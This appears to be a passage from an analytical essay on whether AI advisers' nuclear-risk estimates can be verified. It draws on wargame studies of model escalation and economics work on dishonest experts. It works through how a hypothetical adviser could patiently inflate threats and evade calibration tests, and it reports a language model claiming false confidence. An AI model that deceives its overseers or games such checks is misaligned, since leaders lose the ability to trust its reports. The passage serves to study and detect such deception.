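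The superforecasters have the better records, but *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, explains that they earned them in tournaments about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely beforehand. The organisers avoided near-certainties, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, because almost everyone would get them right. When Tetlock and his co-authors wrote, nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to very unlikely disasters. They expect the benefit of their training methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though they don't know how quickly. Reciprocal scoring needs a panel with a good record, and no panel has one on nuclear war.

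Unlike a proper scoring rule, a method that scores AI advisers on how well they predict each other rewards matching the panel even when the panel is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 1%, but nine advisers have all learned from the same worried analysts to say 5%. Each predicts the others exactly and gets a perfect score. A tenth adviser that says 1% gets a worse score, and could improve it only by exaggerating too.

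### Putting models in imaginary crises

Researchers can also invent a crisis and see what an AI system does in it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

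The models readily used nuclear weapons in the games. For each model, the table shows the share of games in which it reached a given level, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

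In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained.

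The models' predictions of each other's moves are the most relevant result for threat assessment, because they can be checked against the moves made in the game. Payne's scale puts tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. On average, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to act 43 points less aggressively than they did, and Gemini expected them to act 55 points more aggressively. Claude was almost unbiased. Gemini's error is threat inflation, and it was measured over many turns in a few days of computing.

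It is less clear how well the measurement applies to real crises. The opponents were language models that never conceded anything, whereas Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba. An adviser could predict these opponents perfectly and still overestimate how far a human leader would escalate.

### Asking the same question five times

Payne's models played leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study in which models recommend what a state should do, which is closer to an adviser's job. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order every time, for about 380,000 answers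 in all.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

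Many of these answers changed between runs even though nothing important had changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes answers vary somewhat, so a setting with less variation would probably have reduced the disagreement. But a leader who asks only once can't tell whether another run would have given a different answer.

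The same test could work for an adviser that states probabilities. If it gives a 5% chance of attack and then 20% when asked again with the same evidence, at least one figure is wrong. Averaging many answers would give a steadier number but wouldn't remove a bias they all share. Consistency also didn't imply restraint in this study, where Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

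The other variations are harder to interpret. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That gap might reflect prejudice, or it might reflect real differences in nuclear policy. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A good adviser might well react to such a threat, since it is relevant information. Reordering the options or repeating the question is a cleaner test because neither should change the recommendation.

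Agreement between models can also mislead. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models whether states without nuclear weapons should try to get them, and each model's answer was no at least 99% of the time. All eight would have got excellent reciprocal scores. They may agree because the answer is right or because their developers trained them in similar ways, and we can't tell which from the study.

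### Why a simulation cannot check a probability

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The length of the games explains some of the difference. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance per turn would give a 28% chance of at least one use over 16 turns. The rest presumably comes from the set-up, including the deadlines, the opponent and the model's role as leader instead of adviser.

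Both figures depend on what the designers chose to include, so neither is an estimate of how likely nuclear war is. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times Payne's accident rule had raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Without that rule, its rate would have been zero. Jensen and colleagues found that their list of options also mattered. When they reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

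The same problem would arise if researchers asked an adviser for probabilities during the game. Suppose a designer decides that a nuclear alert leads to war 5% of the time. An adviser that estimates 5% would be perfectly calibrated across thousands of simulated crises. If the designer had chosen 1%, the same estimate would be five times too high. The score measures only whether the adviser worked out the designer's rule. Jensen and colleagues don't claim to know the right answers, and they didn't substitute experts' answers because experts disagree too.

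### Which exaggerators would fail?

Together, these checks would catch many problems. The next table applies them to five imaginary advisers answering the question from the 2024 survey. It assumes the true risk is 1%, though nobody knows the actual figure.

| Adviser's estimate for 2045 | Do its numbers fit together? | Is it in the middle half of experts? | Does it repeat its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
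| 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5%, but 8% by 2035 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2%, then 15% when asked in other words | Yes, each time | Yes | No |
| 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checks can identify an adviser whose assessments are incoherent, erratic or far from those of experts. Honest mistakes often show up in these ways, so the checks are well worth running before a government relies on an adviser. Disagreement with experts is weaker evidence of error than the other two failures, because an adviser with better information than the experts would also disagree with them.

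An adviser that always says 5% passes every check, although it overstates the danger fivefold. It even scores better than the accurate adviser when both are compared with the experts, because the experts' median was 5%. The accurate adviser would score better in a comparison with the superforecasters, whose median was 1%. The result therefore depends on who is on the panel, and choosing the right panel would require already knowing the risk.

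## How could a patient adviser exploit the missing ground truth?

A *patient inflater* is an adviser that deliberately overstates threats by small amounts over a long period. It keeps its credibility by exaggerating only when nobody can check its answers and being accurate the rest of the time. Such an adviser is hypothetical for now, but economists have studied dishonest experts for about forty years, usually imagining people with something to sell, and have worked out fairly precisely which of their tricks a test can stop.

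### Buying trust with accuracy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, asks how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, because a liar would make them too. Only actions can show reliability, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Someone with hidden aims can build credibility the same way, and Sobel describes when it benefits them to "cash in" on their reputation.

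A simple example (not Sobel's) shows why a more patient dishonest adviser might behave well for longer. Suppose a deception always works but permanently destroys the adviser's credibility. On most days a deception would gain it 1 unit, but each day there is a 1 in 100 chance of an opportunity worth 50. If the adviser values a gain tomorrow at 99% of the same gain today, waiting for the big opportunity is worth about 25 units, so it stays honest on ordinary days. If it values tomorrow's gain at only half as much as today's, waiting is worth about 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit it could gain now, so it lies at once.

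Good behaviour of this kind is weak evidence of motive. Suppose leaders think there is a 10% chance that their adviser has hidden aims. If they expect a dishonest adviser to reveal itself on one checked question in 20, then 100 clean answers should lower their estimate to less than 0.1%. But an adviser that planned to lie only about nuclear use would give the same 100 answers as an honest one, so if that is the kind of dishonesty the leaders suspect, their estimate should stay at 10%.

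Nuclear questions also remove the main deterrent to lying. In the example, the adviser loses its credibility because someone discovers the deception. If no outcome will ever settle the question, the adviser can use people's trust to deceive them without losing that trust.

Even when outcomes are known, an adviser can pass off lies as honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is unreliable. Their audience can't easily tell a lie from a mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Intelligence about a rival's nuclear intentions is surely at least as unreliable as private information about stocks.

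Patchy checking inflates reputations further. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones who knows which ones are faulty. The seller's public score rises with every fault the seller admits, but falls only when a buyer discovers a fault that the seller hid. If the seller hides a share $u$ of the faults, and buyers discover a share $\gamma$ of the hidden ones, the rules of the model imply that the score settles at

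$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

| Share of hidden faults that buyers discover | Score if the seller hides 20% of faults | Score if the seller hides 50% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Buyers who know what share of exaggerations is discovered can work out from the score how honest the seller really is. Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that the seller then gains nothing by managing the score. Leaders could hardly make the same correction for nuclear warnings, because they don't know what share of exaggerations they would discover. If that share is close to zero, almost any adviser ends up with a nearly perfect score.

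Arcaklioglu and Eksin also ask whether the seller should alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. Usually this has no benefit. If the score adjusts slowly, the seller can't earn more than it would by holding the score at one well-chosen level through steady, moderate dishonesty. One exception is seasonal demand, where alternating earns more. Demand for nuclear advice is somewhat similar because leaders want it mostly in crises, so an adviser might have reason to save some of its exaggeration for them.

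### What calibration could stop with endless data

Even with unlimited outcomes, a calibration test would not prove that a forecaster knows anything. As described earlier, Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* showed that someone ignorant of the weather can become calibrated by randomising. Economists then looked for a better test, and their work grew into a field that Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) describes as "strategic hypothesis testing".

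Most early results were negative. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) covers every test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far. If such a test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows only the test can pass it almost as reliably, whatever happens and however much data the tester collects.

They illustrate this with a test that compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. The ignorant forecaster starts at 50%. After that, it forecasts 0% whenever its past forecasts add up to more than the number of events so far, and 100% whenever they add up to less. The gap between these two totals never exceeds one half, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

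*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to tests whose verdict may require an infinite record. The extension covers every "Borel" test, a class that includes practically any rule someone could write down. Exceptions exist, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no way to construct them.

These theorems concern forecasters who don't know the risk, whereas a patient inflater may know it well and misstate it. The trick in the example wouldn't help an inflater exaggerate, because it works by keeping the average forecast equal to the event's frequency. A forecaster who had used it every year since 1945 to predict nuclear use would have said 50% in the first year and 0% ever since.

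Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert much closer to the inflater, who knows the true probabilities, cares what the listener decides, and has to stay calibrated. They prove that in the long run the expert can merge forecasts but cannot change their average. For example, if tomorrow's weather is the same as today's on 80% of days, an honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these to 60% and 40% can also pass a calibration test, but one who says 100% and 0% fails.

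Blurring can still produce extra alarms. Suppose an adviser forecasts border clashes, and leaders reinforce the border on any day when it gives a chance of at least 5%. Reinforcement costs 5 units and saves 100 if a clash comes (without making one more or less likely), so it starts to pay at 5%. Out of 100 days, ten carry a 9% risk and ninety carry a 1% risk. An honest adviser raises ten alarms. A biased adviser says 5% on the ten dangerous days and also on ten of the quiet ones. The average risk on those 20 days is

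$$\frac{10\times 9\%+10\times 1\%}{20}=5\%$$

so its warnings are perfectly calibrated, and there are twice as many of them.

| Adviser | Alarms | Average forecast over 100 days | Calibrated? | Expected gain to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 at 9% | 1.8% | Yes | 40 units |
| Blurs its forecasts | 20 at 5% | 1.8% | Yes | 0 |
| Says 5% every day | 100 at 5% | 5% | No | −320 units |

A calibrated adviser can raise at most twenty alarms here. If it raised another alarm on a quiet day, the average risk on alarm days would drop below 5%. It also can't regularly state a risk above 9%, because no group of days is that dangerous. Calibration therefore prevents the worst outcome in the table, a border that is always on alert.

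However, the blurred warnings don't help the leaders. Reinforcing the border in response to a 5% risk only breaks even on average, so they do no better than if they had no adviser and never reinforced it. The honest adviser's ten alarms would have gained them 40 units.

The Brier score can in principle reveal blurring, because it measures discrimination as well as calibration. But the difference here is tiny, with an expected score of 0.0171 for the honest adviser and 0.0174 for the biased one. A scorekeeper who sees only 0.0174 has no reason to suspect that 0.0171 was possible.

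Jain and Perchet also consider a listener who ignores calibration and learns from which actions have worked well so far. Against a common type of learner, the expert can do at least as well as under the calibration test, and sometimes better. Leaders who judged their adviser by results alone might therefore be easier to manipulate than leaders who tested calibration.

### What changes when the event is rare

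The limit on the average forecast depends on Jain and Perchet's assumptions of an endless record, stable underlying probabilities, and a penalty for failing the test that is large enough to deter the expert. Nuclear crises meet neither of the first two conditions, and with so few outcomes the penalty would seldom apply.

In the border example, an adviser that said 5% every day would probably get caught within a year. Over 300 days, its forecasts imply about 15 clashes, while the true risk would produce five or six. A test with the usual 5% significance cutoff would expose it about 90% of the time. The same test on 300 nuclear crises would take about 840 years at the past rate of crises.

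An adviser could also hide a rare exaggeration among ordinary forecasts. Calibration tests usually weight each stated probability by how often the forecaster uses it. If an adviser makes 999 accurate daily forecasts about other things and one false forecast of a 90% chance of nuclear attack, the false one adds only about 0.001 to the error, far below the 0.1 permitted in Jain and Perchet's rain example. Scoring the nuclear forecasts separately would prevent this but would leave very few forecasts to score.

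A patient inflater has no need for anything so dramatic. Suppose the true risk of nuclear use is 1% a year and the adviser starts by saying so. It then adds half a percentage point each year, so that by the tenth year it says 5.5%. If nobody uses a nuclear weapon in that time, the probability that its forecasts gave to the quiet decade is

$$0.99\times 0.985\times 0.98\times\cdots\times 0.945=0.72$$

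An adviser that said 1% throughout would have given the record a 90% probability. The record favours that honest figure over the drifting adviser's forecasts by only 1.26 to 1, so a leader who at first thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the drifting adviser a 44% chance. Had the adviser said 5.5% from the beginning, the ratio would have been 1.6 to 1. Drifting upwards therefore weakens the evidence against the adviser, and it also avoids a sudden jump that someone might question.

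If the adviser kept forecasting 5.5% after that, the scorekeeper would need another 48 years without nuclear use to reject its forecasts. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance that somebody used a nuclear weapon during the full 58 years, which would make the adviser seem right.

The adviser can remove even this weak evidence by claiming that each quiet year proves its warnings worked. Suppose it says in the tenth year that the risk would be 5.5% if leaders did nothing, but that its recommended precautions have reduced the risk to 1%. If it has made the same kind of claim every year, its forecast of what would actually happen was always 1%.

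| What the adviser says | Probability it gives to ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% |
| 1%, rising to 5.5% | 72% |
| 1%, rising to 5.5% without precautions, but 1% with them | 90% |

Nobody can now use the record to tell an adviser who inflates threats from an honest one. The claim might also be true, as with the averted crises discussed earlier, so an honest adviser could make it too.

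Gradual drift is also hard to spot in the supporting evidence. The adviser can report every missile movement accurately while slightly increasing the weight it gives each one. Leaders who ask why the figure has risen will get a list of real events that doesn't reveal the change in weighting.

### Tests that are harder to fool

Some tests are harder to pass than calibration. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct one that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing. The expert must submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible sequence of events, instead of announcing one forecast at a time. Whatever random method the expert uses to choose a theory, there are sequences of events on which the expert is bound to fail.

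A nuclear adviser could likewise state, before a crisis, the risk if both sides alerted their forces, the risk if only one did, and so on. This would be useful in itself, because the adviser could not later adjust its reasoning to fit the mood. But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. One version of the test can reject a theory after a finite number of outcomes, but not necessarily soon.

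Another approach is to accept a test that fails some experts who know the truth. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a test based on calibration that uses only past forecasts and outcomes and that an ignorant expert can't manipulate. It fails informed experts only for a "small" set of true probabilities, but "small" has a technical meaning here that doesn't guarantee these failures are unlikely in practice.

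The shortage of cases limits any test of a single adviser, however well designed. If the risk of nuclear use were 5% per crisis, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 crises in a row without nuclear use.

#### A second forecaster

Comparing two advisers is more promising. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called *cross-calibration*. In its example, one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The scorekeeper collects all the periods with this pair of forecasts and checks how often unemployment rose. That frequency can't match both forecasts, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must eventually fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the other one does.

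Cross-calibration would expose the blurred border warnings. On the 20 days when the biased adviser says 5%, an honest and equally well-informed adviser would say 9% on ten and 1% on the other ten. Over many such days, clashes would follow 9% of the first group and 1% of the second. The biased adviser would fail on both groups, although its forecasts are perfectly calibrated when scored alone.

It would take much longer with nuclear crises. Rejecting a forecast of 5% per crisis takes 59 crises in a row without the predicted event, or about 165 years at the past rate. The forecasts also have to be precise. Feinberg and Stewart have forecasters give a range instead of a single probability, and with ranges ten percentage points wide, 1% and 9% would count as the same forecast.

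Comparing two advisers' estimates can still help before any outcome is known. If one adviser puts the risk at 5% and the other puts it at 1%, leaders can ask the first to explain the difference. To avoid such questions, a patient adviser that inflates its estimates would have to stay close to the honest adviser's figure, which limits how much it can exaggerate. But honest experts' estimates of nuclear risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so a fivefold gap might not attract much attention.

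The second adviser also has to be independent, so it can't be a copy of the same model or have learned from the same analysts. If one adviser could see the other's forecasts before giving its own, it could keep its own slightly higher.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, ask whether a test comparing two experts can avoid ever picking the wrong one. Their test uses the ratio of the probabilities that the experts gave to what happened, the calculation that produced 1.26 to 1 for the drifting adviser. They show that an error-free test must remain inconclusive if each expert thought possible everything that the other did. This applies to any two nuclear advisers that never say 0% or 100%, over any finite number of years. Their own test can use an infinite record, which they agree is impractical.

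Another problem is that this research assumes that the experts don't affect events. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) notes this assumption and contrasts it with situations where the people being tested help produce the data. Nuclear warnings are closer to the second case because leaders act on them. Even a well-informed, independent second adviser would see only the crises that the first adviser's warnings had already influenced.

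#### Contracts

Leaders could offer terms that only a real expert would accept, instead of testing forecasts. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) examine a simple contract of this kind in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens. Unlike a charlatan, a real expert can do research before choosing.

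Suppose a contract offers a $45 payment but carries a possible $100 penalty, and there are two possible outcomes. A charlatan who thinks they are equally likely expects to lose $50 in penalties, so turns the contract down. In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, a pilot study would reduce the chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%. An expert who can run the study expects to lose $37.50 in penalties, and accepts if the study costs less than $7.50. No contract can deter every charlatan, because one who feels sure of the answer, rightly or wrongly, will still accept.

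This contract doesn't work for nuclear use. Everyone would name nuclear use as the less likely outcome, whether they thought the risk was 1% or 20%. Research would only change an expert's choice if it could show that nuclear use was more likely than not. Since it almost never could, it wouldn't reduce the expected penalty, and the expert would have no advantage over the charlatan. (It is also hard to imagine anyone collecting the penalty after a nuclear war.)

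A better contract might use more frequent events, such as border clashes or alerts. It would have the usual weakness of proxies, and it would also fail to screen out a patient adviser that inflates threats. Contracts like this screen for knowledge, which such an adviser has, so it would accept the contract, do the research and collect the payment. It could still exaggerate on every question that the contract left out.

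### How plausible is a patient inflater?

No real AI adviser is publicly known to have inflated threats in this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because intelligence agencies keep most of their use of AI secret, and scores can't distinguish an adviser that patiently inflates threats from an honest one that overestimates them.

There are good reasons to think honest error is more likely than deliberate exaggeration. To exaggerate patiently, an adviser would need a goal that raising alarm would serve, and it would have to keep that goal while developers retrained and replaced it. It would also have to predict which questions someone would check, and its many copies would have to exaggerate consistently without giving each other away. An adviser could overstate threats honestly just by having learned from analysts who worry too much.

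Ordinary incentives can produce a milder form of deliberate exaggeration, without any long-term plan. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports how confident it is. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If users assumed that the agent was honest, they would treat any failure as an honest mistake, so the agent could safely claim high confidence when it expected to fail.

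Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true probability of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Miscalibration could not explain this, because the model had been given the correct probability. The model also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances.

They also calculated that the model's reports destroyed 68% of the gains users could have made from handing over tasks. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer contained, which even a user who fully understood the agent's incentives could not recover. The blurred border warnings have the same defect, because a leader who knew that the adviser was mixing dangerous days with quiet ones still couldn't tell which were which.

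This is evidence that a language model will exaggerate when its role rewards it, but not that it will do so patiently. The model in the experiment inflated its confidence in almost every situation and underestimated how secure its reputation was. It bluffed less where theory predicted that it should bluff every time, so its exaggeration looked more like a habit than a careful strategy. The game was also about the model's own abilities, and a nuclear adviser might have quite different incentives. But if developers rewarded an adviser for warnings that leaders read and acted on, they could well teach it to exaggerate unintentionally.

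The experiment also shows how to get evidence about motive. Arghal and colleagues could identify strategic exaggeration because they knew what information the model had. Nobody can tell a nuclear adviser the true risk, but researchers could give copies of the adviser identical evidence and change only what leaders will do with the answer.

For the border forecasts, researchers could tell one copy of the adviser that leaders act at 5% and another that leaders act at 3%. An honest adviser would give the same forecasts both times, even if it tended to overestimate the risk. An adviser that blurred its forecasts to raise as many alarms as possible would issue 20 warnings at 5% to the first group of leaders and 40 at 3% to the second. Researchers would need to ask for the risk if leaders did nothing, because their response might change the risk. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than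 finding one, because an adviser that recognised the experiment could give the same forecasts both times.

Other evidence would have to come from inside the system and from the people who built it. Researchers could compare the probability an adviser reaches in its intermediate reasoning with the one it gives leaders, although the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer. Training records might show whether developers had rewarded accurate forecasts or alarming ones, and whether an upward drift in the adviser's estimates began with new intelligence or with a new version of the model.
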